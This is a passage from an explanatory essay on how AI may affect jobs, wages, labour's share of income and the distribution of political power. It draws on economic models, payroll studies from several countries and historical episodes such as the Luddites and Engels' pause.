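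Norbert Wiener was more alarmed. He was the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. On 13 August 1949, two months after Turing's interview with *The Times*, Wiener wrote to Walter Reuther, president of the United Automobile Workers. He had refused a large company's request for advice on making automatic control devices. He told Reuther that cheap computing machines would lead to "the factory without employees", and that under the existing system the resulting unemployment "can only be disastrous". He guessed that the crisis would come in ten to twenty years. He suggested that the union either secure the profits of the new machines for labour or help to suppress the idea. In 1969, twenty years after the letter, American unemployment averaged 3.5%.

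Ricardo and Wiener both explained how machines take work away, but it is harder to say how much work comes back and who gets it.

### Tasks, wages and the labour share

Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo built the model that most economists now use to study how machines replace workers, and *Automation and New Tasks* (2019) explains it accessibly. The model treats production as a range of tasks instead of a set of jobs. The tasks are ordered from those where machines have the greatest advantage to those where people do. Machines do every task below a certain point in this order, and people do the rest. Automation moves that point up.

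Suppose an insurance company employs clerks to read claims, check them against policies, call claimants and settle disputes. It then buys software that does the reading and checking. Each claim now needs fewer hours of clerks' time, which is the displacement effect. But each claim also costs less to handle. If the company cuts its prices and sells more policies, it needs more people to call claimants and settle disputes, and customers who save on insurance can spend the money on other things people make. This added demand for workers is the productivity effect. The company may also need people for work that did not exist before, such as auditing the software's decisions. This is the new-task effect, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call reinstatement.

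A simple identity shows how the three effects combine:

wage = labour share × output ÷ workers

The labour share is the part of national income that goes to workers rather than to the owners of capital. By definition, workers' total earnings equal the labour share times output. Displacement lowers the labour share, new tasks raise it, and the productivity effect raises output.

Take an economy with 100 workers, an output of $10 million and a labour share of 60%. The average worker earns $60,000. If automation lowers the labour share to 50% and output stays the same, the average falls to $50,000. Output has to reach $12 million before it returns to $60,000, so wages rise only if output grows by more than 20%. A larger fall in the labour share calls for much more growth:

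| Labour share falls from 60% to | Wages rise only if output grows by more than |
|---|---|
| 50% | 20% |
| 40% | 50% |
| 30% | 100% |
| 15% | 300% |
| 6% | 900% |

These are averages over a fixed number of workers. If some of them lose their jobs, the wages of the rest can stay steady or rise while total pay falls, so steady wages do not rule out harm to workers.

Whether output grows enough depends on how much cheaper the machines are. In the simplest version of the model, buyers spend the same amount on every task, and the labour share is just the fraction of tasks that people do. A fall from 60% to 50% then means that machines have taken over a tenth of all tasks. With the stock of machines fixed, the gain in output is given by:

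growth in the logarithm of output = fraction of tasks automated × ln(human cost ÷ machine cost)

For 20% growth, the left side must be ln(1.2), or 0.182. Dividing by 0.1 gives 1.82, the logarithm of a cost ratio of about 6.2, so the machines would have to do these tasks, on average, for less than a sixth of what people cost. A machine that costs only slightly less than a person replaces just as much work but adds hardly anything to output. Acemoglu and Restrepo call such inventions "so-so technologies" and think they threaten wages more than brilliant ones do.

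This calculation covers the short run because it assumes a fixed stock of machines. When machines become more useful, businesses build more of them, and output rises further. The supply of workers doesn't grow in the same way, so the tasks that only people can do become the scarce part of production. In the model's long run, wages therefore end up higher than they started, as long as people have enough tasks left.

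Acemoglu and Restrepo also estimated the effects for the United States. Between 1947 and 1987, displacement reduced the demand for labour by about 0.5% a year, and new tasks raised it by about the same amount. From 1987 to 2017, displacement reduced demand by about 0.7% a year, and new tasks offset only half of that. They inferred both effects from changes in the labour share of each industry, so they could have counted something else that lowers the share, such as a dominant firm raising its prices, as displacement.

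### Why earlier machines left so many jobs

The share of American workers on farms fell from 41% in 1900 to 2% in 2000. David Autor, an economist at MIT, uses this example in *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?* (2015) and argues that people notice the tasks a machine takes over but overlook the ones it makes more valuable. Most work needs many steps, and if a machine makes some of them cheap and reliable, there is more to gain from doing the others well.

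Autor's best-known example, which he took from the economist James Bessen, is the cash machine. The number of cash machines in the United States grew from about 100,000 in 1995 to 400,000 in 2010, yet the number of bank tellers rose slightly between 1980 and 2010, from about 500,000 to 550,000. Each branch needed fewer tellers, so branches became cheaper to run and banks opened more of them. Tellers spent less time counting notes and more time selling loans and other services, work that the machines had made more useful. Banking by telephone and computer later replaced many of these tasks too. Branches closed, and by 2023 only about 350,000 tellers were left.

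Job losses also depend on demand. Farming lost most of its jobs because people did not eat many times more when food became cheaper. They spent the savings on other things, such as medicine and restaurants, and new jobs appeared there. Autor and colleagues estimated that about 60% of Americans working in 2018 had job titles that did not exist in 1940.

Many of Britain's handloom weavers never saw the benefits, though their grandchildren did. Power looms drove down the weavers' pay, and their number fell from roughly 240,000 in the 1820s to about 40,000 by 1850.

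Autor gave another reason why jobs had survived, but it now looks weaker. Programmers could automate only what they could write down as rules, and people cannot state the rules behind much of what they do, such as recognising a face or judging whether an argument persuades. He named this obstacle after the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". A language model avoids this obstacle by learning from examples instead of written rules.

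### When machines can do every task

In the task model, people keep their wages because machines still cannot do some tasks. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh examine what happens without that assumption. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means a machine that can do any task a person can. They rank tasks by how much computation each needs and let the amount that machines can manage grow over time. The outcome depends on the tasks that need the most computation.

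If there are always harder tasks that people can do and machines cannot yet do, automation can continue forever and wages can rise with it. But if human abilities have an upper limit, machines eventually reach it. Korinek and Suh model two cases of this, one taking twenty years and the other five. In both, wages collapse near the end of the process, because an employer will not pay a person more than it costs to have a machine do the same work. Wages can begin to fall earlier if automation outpaces investment in new machines, because too many people then compete for the remaining tasks.

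Ricardo wrote in a June 1821 letter to the economist John Ramsay McCulloch that if machines could do all the work, there would be "no demand for labour".

That is a little too strong, because people can still find work when machines are better at everything, as long as the machines are scarce and have more valuable things to do. Lawyers who type faster than their secretaries still employ them for the same reason. But this guarantees only some work at some wage, which could be too low to live on. In *We Won't Be Missed* (2025), Restrepo takes a milder view than Korinek and Suh. He expects wages to settle at the cost of the computing power needed to replace a worker, while output keeps growing with the supply of computers. Workers need not become poorer, but labour's share of income would shrink towards zero. This carries the bottom of the table above further, with output growing just fast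 enough to hold wages up.

Both results concern a future in which machines can do everything, including physical work, but the measurements so far come from an economy in which language models can do part of many office jobs.

### Young workers on American payrolls

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from ADP, which handles payrolls for American employers. Their main sample follows the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026 and contains between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers. They divided occupations into fifths by AI exposure, an estimate of how far a language model could take over or speed up an occupation's tasks. They compared employment with its level in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

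They found no widespread loss of jobs. Total employment in the sample grew by about 6%, and even in the most exposed fifth of occupations it grew by about 4%. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and rose by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young people in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). A year earlier the gap had been 15%. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed fifths grew by about 10%.

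The difference came from hiring, not from employers dismissing young workers more often. Young workers left exposed jobs less often than before. Base pay hardly diverged, but the records leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in the well-paid occupations where exposure is high.

The researchers also used data on what people ask Claude, Anthropic's language model, to do, separating tasks that users hand over from tasks they work on with Claude. Where handing over tasks was one standard deviation more common, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew by about 10 percentage points less. Working with Claude had no clear link to young people's employment and a small positive link to that of workers over 40. The task model would predict this pattern if AI displaces beginners and makes experienced workers more productive.

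Several other things happened at about the same time, and the researchers tried to rule them out:

- **Interest rates.** The US central bank began raising rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT. Between the most and least exposed fifths, young workers' employment growth differed by 17.9 percentage points, and by 17.8 after allowing for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates. That allowance rests on data from before 2020 and may understate the effect on office work. But the gap also went on widening long after rates had peaked.
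- **The slump in technology.** Technology firms had hired heavily during the pandemic, and a tax change in 2022 made software development more expensive. Leaving out computer occupations barely alters the result, and leaving out technology firms shrinks it only slightly.
- **Offshoring and remote work.** A company can move a job abroad more easily if people can do it from home. Yet exposed occupations also fared worse among jobs that people cannot do from home, such as receptionist and bank teller, so offshoring is unlikely to be the whole explanation.
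- **Education.** This is the most serious difficulty. Allowing for the share of graduates in each occupation cuts the gap from 17.9 points to 9.1. With the interest-rate and remote-work allowances added, it is 8.0 with a standard error of 5.7, which is too imprecise to exclude zero.

The result for education has two possible explanations. The pandemic may have left recent graduates less well prepared, in which case AI gets too much of the blame. Or AI may be replacing the kind of knowledge universities teach, in which case controlling for education removes part of the effect the researchers want to measure.

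The business cycle also affects the figures. Exposed occupations did unusually well in the pandemic, gaining about 13 points on the least exposed by mid-2020. They have since lost about 30 points, of which the first 13 reversed that gain. The other 17 are harder to explain as a return to normal, because the decline continued for more than three years after the gain was gone.

The gap may also be smaller in the country as a whole. Between 2022 and 2024 it was 13.2 points in the payroll data but 2.2 in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, and the survey figure could easily be due to chance. The two sources give similar results for professional, information and financial services but differ for education, health and public administration, where the survey shows faster growth in exposed jobs. The ADP payroll sample contains few very small firms, so some young people may have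 found work in firms outside it.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the decline. Research from Brookings, an American policy institute, describes several other studies that compare employment trends with exposure to AI, all of which establish correlations. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, notes that other researchers have found similar declines in the hiring of exposed young workers in the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022.

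### France, Canada and Denmark

A study by the Banque de France and the business school HEC Paris, published on 8 October 2026, combined administrative records of hiring and departures from January 2019 to March 2026 with a survey of how firms use generative AI. Between November 2022 and March 2026, new permanent contracts for people aged 21 to 29 fell by 28.3% in the occupations most exposed to AI and by 7.5% in the least exposed, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés*. The gap of 20.8 points shrank with age, to 3.8 points among people over 50. Young people's hiring on all contracts fell by 22.1% in exposed occupations and rose by 1% in occupations that need physical presence, so firms had not merely switched to temporary contracts. ChannelNews' *28,3% de CDI en moins pour les jeunes entre 2022 et 2026* puts the loss at 75,000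 permanent contracts over a year.

These numbers, which look worse than the American ones, measure how many people were hired, whereas the 19% measures how many people have jobs. Alliancy's *Les recrutements des jeunes décrochent dans les métiers exposés* (2026) reports that departures of young people from permanent contracts also fell, by 23% in exposed occupations and 6% in the least exposed. Employers need fewer replacements when fewer people leave, so the number in work may have changed much less than the number hired.

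The researchers then looked at about 6,000 firms, of which nearly 600 said early in 2026 that they used AI intensively. Hiring of young people had fared worse at these firms than at the others, but their total employment had not fallen significantly by comparison. The main weakness is that the survey measured AI use only in 2026, well after the hiring gap had opened. A firm may have cut hiring because it adopted AI, or it may have adopted AI after some other pressure had made it cut back. Alliancy lists higher interest rates, the technology slump and remote work among the other possible causes. Hiring figures by occupation also cannot show whether a French firm filled a vacant post with software or with a programmer abroad.

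Young French software developers and engineers were hit hardest, with a 42% fall in permanent hires. The other explanations are also most plausible for this group. In March, INSEE's *With the rise of generative artificial intelligence, digital investment is contributing more* (2026) reported that employment in information technology was falling in both France and the United States.

Statistics Canada, by contrast, examined labour force surveys from 2006 to August 2026 and found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring or increased job departures. HeadTopics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* gives the hiring rates for people aged 15 to 29. In occupations with little exposure to AI, the rate fell from 4% in the six months before November 2022 to 3.3% in the six months before August 2026. In the occupations where AI could most easily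 replace people, it fell from 3.2% to 3%. If AI were the main cause of the decline, the rate should have fallen more in the second group.

Tahsin Mehdi, who co-wrote the study, said it was hard to separate the effects of AI from those of American tariffs and sharp changes in immigration. Hiring in jobs that involve a lot of coding fell from 2.5% to 1.9%, but it had been above 5% around 2020 and 2021, so firms may only have been correcting for earlier over-hiring. Statistics Canada had reached a similar conclusion in January. *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026) found that employment had generally grown whether or not AI could do the work.

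Comparing exposed jobs with sheltered ones helps separate the effect of AI from that of the business cycle, since a general slowdown should affect both groups. The comparison works less well if tariffs reduce factory jobs while AI reduces office jobs, because two separate causes can then produce similar declines. Canada's age group is also much wider than the American one, and a 16-year-old working in a shop has little in common with a new graduate in an office. The Bank of Canada took another approach and found that, since 2019, unemployed people in highly exposed occupations had found it increasingly hard to get work compared with those in less exposed ones. Job losses and resignations had stayed about equal between the two groups. This resembles the American and French pattern, but it began about three years before ChatGPT was released, so ChatGPT could not have started it.

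Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard have the best design for isolating AI's effects, though they studied older technology. For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), they surveyed about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI in 2023 and 2024, and linked the answers to official records of earnings and hours. They compared chatbot users with non-users in the same occupation, and workplaces that encouraged chatbots with workplaces that did not. Interest rates and the business cycle affect both sides of these comparisons in much the same way. They found practically no difference in earnings or hours, and could rule out average effects larger than 1%.

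In the Danish research, chatbot users saved about 3% of their working time, but only 3% to 7% of the productivity gain reached them as higher earnings. About 8% of workers reported new tasks, including some who did not use chatbots themselves, such as teachers who now had to check whether pupils had used them. Alliancy described the research similarly in October 2026, saying that tasks had been reorganised with no detectable average fall in income or hours.

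This comparison misses anything that affects a whole occupation. If every employer hires fewer beginners because it expects AI to do their work, users and non-users are harmed equally. An average over everyone in an occupation can also hide a loss among people in their early twenties. Most importantly, the Danish result is good evidence about the chatbots of 2023 and 2024, which answered questions, but much weaker evidence about the agents of 2026, which can carry out long pieces of work on their own.

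The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (DG Trésor, 2026) concludes that nobody can yet determine the total effect, because little time has passed and firms still make only modest use of AI. But it reports a first round of redundancies attributable to AI, mainly in finance and information technology.

### Output, prices and pay

Displacement should do the least harm where the productivity effect is strong. Programming ought to be a favourable case, since AI has changed it more than almost any other occupation. Hao He and colleagues followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI (*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, July 2026). Pull requests, or proposed changes to the code, doubled per developer, and the share that the firm later had to undo did not rise.

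Pull requests are only a step towards a product, though, and developers told to double them can also split their work into smaller pieces. MIT Sloan's article on research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026), reports that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not grow to match.

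The task model can explain this difference. Suppose that writing code takes up 36% of the time needed for a release, and that AI makes it 2.8 times as fast (a rise of 180%). Coding then takes about 13% of the original total time, while the other work still takes 64%. A release therefore takes 77% as long as before, and the same team can produce about 30% more of them. The bottleneck is now deciding what to build, reviewing it and testing it. For now this protects the people who do that work, but it also limits the growth in output that would create jobs elsewhere. Neither piece of research measured employment, so neither can show whether the firms hired fewer programmers as a result.

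The wider economy has also gained less than might be expected from the tools. Genre and Parpais (2026) surveyed French firms with 20 or more employees for the Banque de France and found that 67% used generative AI, but only 31% of those users had seen productivity gains so far. The firms expected larger gains and a moderately negative effect on employment over the next three years, but they did not expect their selling prices to fall significantly. This is discouraging because the productivity effect depends largely on lower prices, which let customers buy more. Competition may still force prices down later.

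The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November that output per hour in US businesses outside farming was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year before. If AI pushed the labour share down from 60% to 50%, output per hour would have to grow by 20% to keep hourly pay from falling. At 2.1% a year, that would take almost nine years, so hourly pay would fall if the labour share dropped that far sooner.

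The labour share of American income is falling. Employees' pay and benefits came to 49.6% of gross domestic income in the same quarter, according to *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (International Business Times, December 2026). The year is on course to be the first since records began in 1929 with a share below half.

AI does not explain all of the decline in labour's share of income, which was about 58% in 1970 and fell mostly before chatbots were widely used. Economists have blamed earlier automation, the move of manufacturing to cheaper countries, weaker unions and the market power of large companies, and a single national figure cannot separate their effects. The share also tends to fall when profits recover quickly in an economic upswing. Gross income includes the wear and ageing of equipment, so heavy spending on computer chips that last only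 a few years can lower labour's share without replacing any workers.

Average pay rose considerably even as workers' share of output fell from 58% to 49.6%. With that drop, output per worker had to grow by 17% to keep average pay level, and it has more than doubled since 1970.

### Whether intellectual work has been spared

Turing was right to expect that machines would affect intellectual work, and the new ones have affected it first. Machines that write have arrived sooner than the robots he expected to replace servants. The French researchers place interpreters, translators, journalists and financial analysts among the most exposed occupations, and nurses, childminders and skilled manual workers among the least.

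His argument that machines can replace the masters wherever their work becomes routine also has some support. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young people's employment grew more slowly in occupations that depend on knowledge people can write down and teach, while experienced workers' employment grew faster in occupations that depend on knowledge gained through practice. Only the pattern for experienced workers remains statistically significant after adjusting for education.

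So the masters have mostly kept their posts, but fewer people are getting the chance to train as their successors. ChannelNews warns that firms which save money on junior posts now will be short of experienced staff later. Firms could avoid that shortage if machines learned to do the senior work too, but machines would then replace the masters, as Turing predicted.

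## How lost work could shift income and power

Many economists expect machines to make the world richer but still fear the transition, because it could last longer than a working life. The gains from mechanization came too late to help most of the Luddites and handloom weavers.

Most of the stocking frames the Luddites smashed were of a type William Lee had invented in 1589. According to an old story, Elizabeth I refused him a patent because the machine would take away her poor subjects' work. By 1811 the stocking-makers of Nottinghamshire had earned their living on frames for generations. They were angry with employers who used the frames to make shoddy stockings at low rates of pay. In Yorkshire the croppers, who finished woollen cloth with heavy hand shears, objected to a machine that could do their job.

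Few of these workers could vote, and Parliament had banned trade unions. In 1812 it made frame-breaking punishable by death. The government sent about 12,000 soldiers to the counties where there was unrest, and in January 1813 the authorities at York hanged seventeen men.

### Engels' pause

In 1845 Friedrich Engels accused English industrialists of growing rich on the misery of their workers. In *Engels' pause*, the economic historian Robert Allen (2009) gave Engels's name to the decades when British output per worker grew but real wages (what workers' pay could buy) barely changed.

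| Period | Growth in output per worker | Growth in real wages |
|---|---|---|
| 1780–1840 | 46% | 12% |
| 1840–1900 | 90% | 123% |

The pause in wage growth was most severe between 1800 and 1830, when output per worker grew by 0.63% a year but real wages did not grow. Labour's share of national income fell from about 60% in the late 18th century to about 50% by the middle of the 19th. The share going to profits rose from 20% to more than 40%.

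Allen argues that wages lagged behind output because of how the economy grew, not because of bad harvests and wars. The new technology required a lot of capital, so the yearly return on capital rose from about 10% to over 20%. Owners invested part of their profits in more factories and railways. By the middle of the century they had built up enough capital for the technology, and wages began to rise with output. Wages could catch up only because the new factories needed people to run them.

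Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, disputes much of this. He used newer estimates of output and distinguished two ways to adjust wages for prices. Dividing pay by the cost of living shows how much workers could buy, while dividing it by the price of everything Britain produced shows how much of the output they received. The two measures diverged because exports such as cotton cloth fell in price faster than the things workers bought. By the second measure, labour's share rose slightly, from 55.8% in 1800 to 60.2% in 1860, and profits grew at the expense of landlords' rents.

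Crafts concludes that economists looking for a case of fast technical progress badly hurting labour's share "must look elsewhere" than the Industrial Revolution. But by his figures, workers' living standards rose by only 11.6% in the fifty years after 1770, while output per worker rose by 15.9%. Other historians' estimates of the rise in living standards from 1780 to 1840 are as high as 46.5%, which would mean that living standards rose without a pause, though Crafts sees no good reason to prefer them. All of these figures are averages, so they don't show how differently mill engineers and ruined handloom weavers fared.

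### What people gain from being needed

The British government of 1812 could hang machine-breakers, but it still needed workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Over the next century, ordinary people gained power from that need because workers could strike and soldiers could refuse orders. In Petrograd in 1917, the tsar fell within days of the city's garrison joining the crowds it had orders to shoot. Workers can still strike. In *Empowering American Workers in the Age of AI*, Bharat Ramamurti cites the American screenwriters whose 2023 strike won a rule against studios using AI to generate original content in their place.

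*Crisis without Collapse* (2026), a theory of why capitalism survives its crises, describes how those crises can bring lasting gains. An elite threatened with revolt concedes just enough to prevent it. Once the danger passes, the elite has no reason to keep its promises, so the gains last only if people secure them with something harder to undo, such as the right to vote. The paper cites Aidt and Jensen, who found that European governments between 1820 and 1938 tended to extend the vote when revolution threatened. Bismarck introduced social insurance in Germany in the 1880s while banning the socialist party whose supporters he was trying to win over.

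But being needed gives people power only if they can withhold what others need from them. After the Black Death made labour scarce all over Europe, English peasants used the scarcity to win better pay and escape serfdom, but in much of eastern Europe the lords eventually tied peasants more tightly to the land. If machines can supply what people now provide, people will gain nothing by withholding it, even if they are free to do so.

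### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), the best-known account of where this could lead, describes a step-by-step loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as machines replace people in each. The paper argues that these systems serve people partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and partly because the systems would break down without people to run them. AI can weaken both people's steering and the systems' dependence on them without any machine seizing control.

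A company that replaces its workers with cheaper machines undercuts one that doesn't, so even reluctant employers do the same. People who lose their wages also lose their influence as customers, and companies make less of what they want. AI systems take over decisions about lending, hiring and investment because they decide faster. Total output might boom even as this happens. People could keep a comfortable income but have less and less say in what the economy does. In the worse case, machines and their owners could outbid them for land and energy until they could not afford necessities.

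Culture has depended on people to pass it on, so beliefs that ruined their followers tended to die out with them. Machines that write songs, news and political arguments, and keep people company, would remove that limit. Ideas could then spread because they hold attention or suit the machines' owners, even if they harm the people who adopt them.

The state depends on citizens to pay taxes, staff its offices and serve in its army. A government funded by taxes on AI companies, with machines as its clerks and police, could neglect its citizens without going bankrupt or risking a mutiny. Its laws might also become too complicated for anyone to follow without an AI system to explain them.

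Kulveit and colleagues think each of these changes would speed up the others. Rich AI companies could lobby for laws that favour them and pay for media that make those laws seem natural. A public that saw human judgement as slow and unsafe would hand over more decisions, and a government afraid of falling behind its rivals would subsidise the process. They suggest slowing it by measuring how much income and influence people still have, taxing AI revenue and keeping important decisions under human oversight.

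People tend to answer a worry about one system by relying on another. They expect the state to tax the machines and voters to keep the state honest. *Gradual Disempowerment Shell Games and Flinches* compares this to a shell game, in which the problem is always under a different cup. Each answer is reasonable on its own, but the systems would all be losing their need for people at the same time.

Some states, many of them dependent on oil, already live on income that needs few workers. Political scientists call them rentier states. The Intelligence Curse, a series of essays by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, argues that governments and companies that get their income from AI would have the same reasons to neglect ordinary people, with higher stakes. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) draws the same comparison but overstates it by claiming that most citizens of Venezuela,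 Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is not true of Saudi Arabia or Oman. Rulers in those two countries share a good deal of the oil money with their citizens but very little power, which may be a better guide to what an AI-funded state would do.

Norway was already an established democracy when it found oil in 1969, and its voters have kept control of both the government and the money. That suggests a country can protect itself if it settles people's rights before the new income arrives. But Norway still needs its citizens to work and pay taxes, so its government has never been fully tempted to neglect them.

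### Everyone, or everyone but a few

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts much of this but denies that humanity as a whole would lose power. It argues that if wages vanished, all income would go to the owners of capital, who are people. Even if AI systems earned their own money, governments could tax more than half of it away. People with money would still decide which films and songs succeed. The paper also doubts that the few dozen people running the leading governments and AI companies would let themselves lose power while truthful AI advisers were warning them. It considers it more likely that a small group would end up with nearly all the power.

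This reply depends on the advisers being truthful and the law continuing to protect owners who contribute nothing else. The critic also suggests that it could fail if companies that hand everything to slightly untrustworthy AI systems outgrow more careful ones, while people adopt beliefs that excuse what they are doing.

It would make little difference to most people whether nobody held power or a few hundred others did. Ownership is already very unequal. In *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy*, the economist Paul Krugman expects AI to slow wage growth rather than cause mass unemployment. He still thinks a fall in workers' share of income would speed America's slide into oligarchy, because the extra income goes mostly to a small class that already has great political influence.

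### Paying people off or keeping them down

An elite that fears unrest can share its wealth or suppress the protest. Acemoglu, Gitmez and Shadmehr (2026), in *Automation and Repression*, built a mathematical model of this choice. Workers in it live on wages, capitalists own the machines, and a successful revolt confiscates the capital. If the government neither shares nor represses, then:

chance that the regime survives = (labour share ÷ capital share) ÷ strength of the threat

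If the strength of the threat is set at 1, the regime has a 67% chance of surviving when labour's share of income is 40%, but only a 25% chance when it is 20%. Each company ignores this risk when it automates, because its own machines hardly affect labour's overall share. Capitalists as a group would therefore prefer less automation than the market produces, unless they can remove the danger another way.

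Sharing the gains reduces the danger of revolt, but the more work the machines take, the more the capitalists have to give away. Repression costs a fixed fraction of output, so it becomes the better option for capitalists as machines accumulate, unless it is very expensive or the threat of revolt is weak. This remains true even if companies can invent new tasks for people.

Democracy doesn't escape it either. When nearly everything is automated, the model's capitalists gain by overthrowing a democracy if it taxes them at more than:

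1 − (1 − chance that the new regime falls) × (1 − cost of repression)

If the new regime has a 10% chance of falling and repression costs 20% of output, the limit is 28%. If AI surveillance cut the cost of repression to 5%, the limit would drop to about 15%, well below what many democracies collect now.

These percentages are only illustrations, since nobody knows the real costs, and Acemoglu and colleagues call for evidence. Their model also assumes that capitalists act as one, which real capitalists seldom do. Acemoglu and colleagues give historical examples of both choices: Mexico repressed miners who feared displacement, while the United States found new ways to compensate its miners after the coal strikes of 1902 and 1943. Very rich democracies have hardly ever collapsed, which counts against the model, but all of them have depended heavily on paid workers, and the model describes what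 happens when that dependence ends.

### Votes without wages

People who lose their jobs still have an equal vote. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal study that proposes letting AI agents operate through a new kind of corporation, responds to the fear of disempowerment by arguing that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI.

There is some reason to expect voters to resist AI if it takes jobs. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, an essay from May 2026, cites estimates that each extra percentage point of American unemployment lowers the vote share of the president's party by about one point. It predicts a real backlash if unemployment rises by two points and the public blames AI. People also react when their neighbours or children cannot find work, so the backlash may include far more voters than those who lose their jobs. They could demand a halt to AI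 in whole industries. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment for assuming that AI will keep improving without interruption, and angry voters could interrupt it.

Votes are enough only if elections stay fair and officials carry out the results, even when those results go against companies that provide most of the government's income. A leader who ignores an election today has to worry that the police and the army will not obey. If machines did the work of the police and the army, someone would have to make them refuse unlawful orders and ensure that the leader could not alter the machines.

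Pensioners are the best evidence that people can keep influence after they stop working. In *How Policies Make Citizens* (2003), the political scientist Andrea Campbell showed how Social Security, the American state pension, helped turn older people into the country's most politically active age group. British governments have promised since 2010 to raise the state pension each year by the highest of earnings growth, inflation or 2.5%, and have broken that promise only once.

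But pensioners have advantages that a jobless population might lack. Many believe they have paid for their pensions, and younger voters accept the cost partly because they expect to grow old. Pensioners also live in countries whose governments still need everyone else to work. Their success shows that some people can have influence without jobs, but not that a whole population can. People without work would need a claim on income that others regard as being as well earned as a pension, and enough organisation to defend it.

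### Sharing the gains

If AI makes a country richer, there is enough money to compensate everyone who loses. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) models this with taxes on workers whose pay AI raises and subsidies for those it replaces. The tax starts at zero and rises as AI spreads. Its size depends heavily on how many people lose. Suppose everyone earns $60,000, and AI then cuts some people's pay to $20,000 and raises the rest to $300,000. If half the workers lose, a 13% tax on the winners restores the losers' incomes. If four-fifths lose, the tax must be 53%, and higher still if some winners work less or move abroad.

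The right policy also depends on how far automation has gone. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) compares proposals in three cases: AI as a tool that people use, AI that does some essential tasks alone, and AI that does all of them. Retraining and wage subsidies can help in the first two cases but are not much use in the third, when there are no jobs to train for. People would then need a share of the capital, or of the taxes on it.

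AI companies have made offers of their own. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* reports that OpenAI has proposed a 32-hour week without loss of pay, a public wealth fund and a tax on robots, and that Anthropic has proposed wealth funds, taxes on computing power and help for displaced workers. The paper argues that such offers are unlikely to hold, because Americans won the New Deal through strikes and the threat of something more radical.

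Senator Bernie Sanders went much further in June 2026, proposing a fund that would give the public a half stake in the largest American AI companies. Financial Express' *Tech layoffs are surging* reports a poll of 1,690 adults in which 69% supported "forcing" companies to hand over that much stock. The article also mentions the difficulty such funds would have in earning the best return for citizens while building up the nation's own AI industry.

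Alaska has paid residents a yearly dividend from an oil fund since 1982. In 2016, when the state was short of money, its governor cut the dividend by about half. The state's supreme court ruled that he could, because the state constitution protected the fund but not the payments. Any public share in AI would have the same weakness unless the law protected the payments themselves and people kept the power to enforce it. That is a reason to act early. The case for token taxes, which would charge AI companies for the text their systems process, depends on passing them before governments lose the incentive to do so.

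A dividend can replace the income of workers displaced by AI, but it does not restore their power to strike. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes a tax on AI services with rebates, along with an arrangement that would give people leverage like that of workers who can withhold their labour. This arrangement would work only if neither companies nor governments could easily get round a refusal.

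### Concentrated power or wider expertise

AI could also spread power by giving ordinary people abilities that used to take years of training. According to Gonçalves, Turing hoped that machines would weaken intellectual elites. David Autor has argued that AI could let people without elite degrees take on some of the work of doctors, lawyers and programmers. *AI Risk and the Resource Curse* argues that AI controlled by a few people could leave everyone else powerless, and recommends making it available to all.

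The best evidence for this hope comes from *Generative AI at Work* (2025), in which Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support agents. An AI assistant that suggested replies helped them solve 15% more problems per hour on average. Beginners gained most, and the most skilled agents gained little. But an employer can use such an assistant to hire less experienced people or fewer people. Access to expertise raises people's incomes only while they still add something the machine can't provide alone.

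If the hopeful view is right, the pay of beginners should move closer to that of experts, more people without degrees should enter skilled occupations, and small firms should take business from large ones. So far, the fall in young people's employment in exposed American occupations is evidence against this. Lower prices could still let more people afford expert help, such as a lawyer, including some who lose their jobs.

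Signs that income and power are concentrating would include workers' share of income continuing to fall while profits go to a few companies, access to the strongest AI models being limited to a small group, and governments getting more of their revenue from AI than from wages. As a baseline, Hadshar (2025) reports in *Extreme power concentration* that no company yet earns as much as 1% of the world's income and that more than 2 billion people live in electoral democracies.

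## Why being matched by a machine might diminish people

A person could keep a good income and an equal vote and still feel that thinking machines had taken something away. Turing expected his radio listeners to feel humbled even if they could switch the machines off. The reasoning behind that feeling runs roughly as follows:

1. People have worth, or standing, because they are superior to everything else on Earth.
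2. They are superior because they can reason.
3. Machines will reason as well as people, or better.
4. So people will lose worth, or standing.

"Standing" here means rank in ability, like a tennis player's ranking, while "worth" means a being's claim to care and respect for its own sake. If a machine reasons better than anyone, people lose first place at reasoning, but they lose worth only if the first premise is true.

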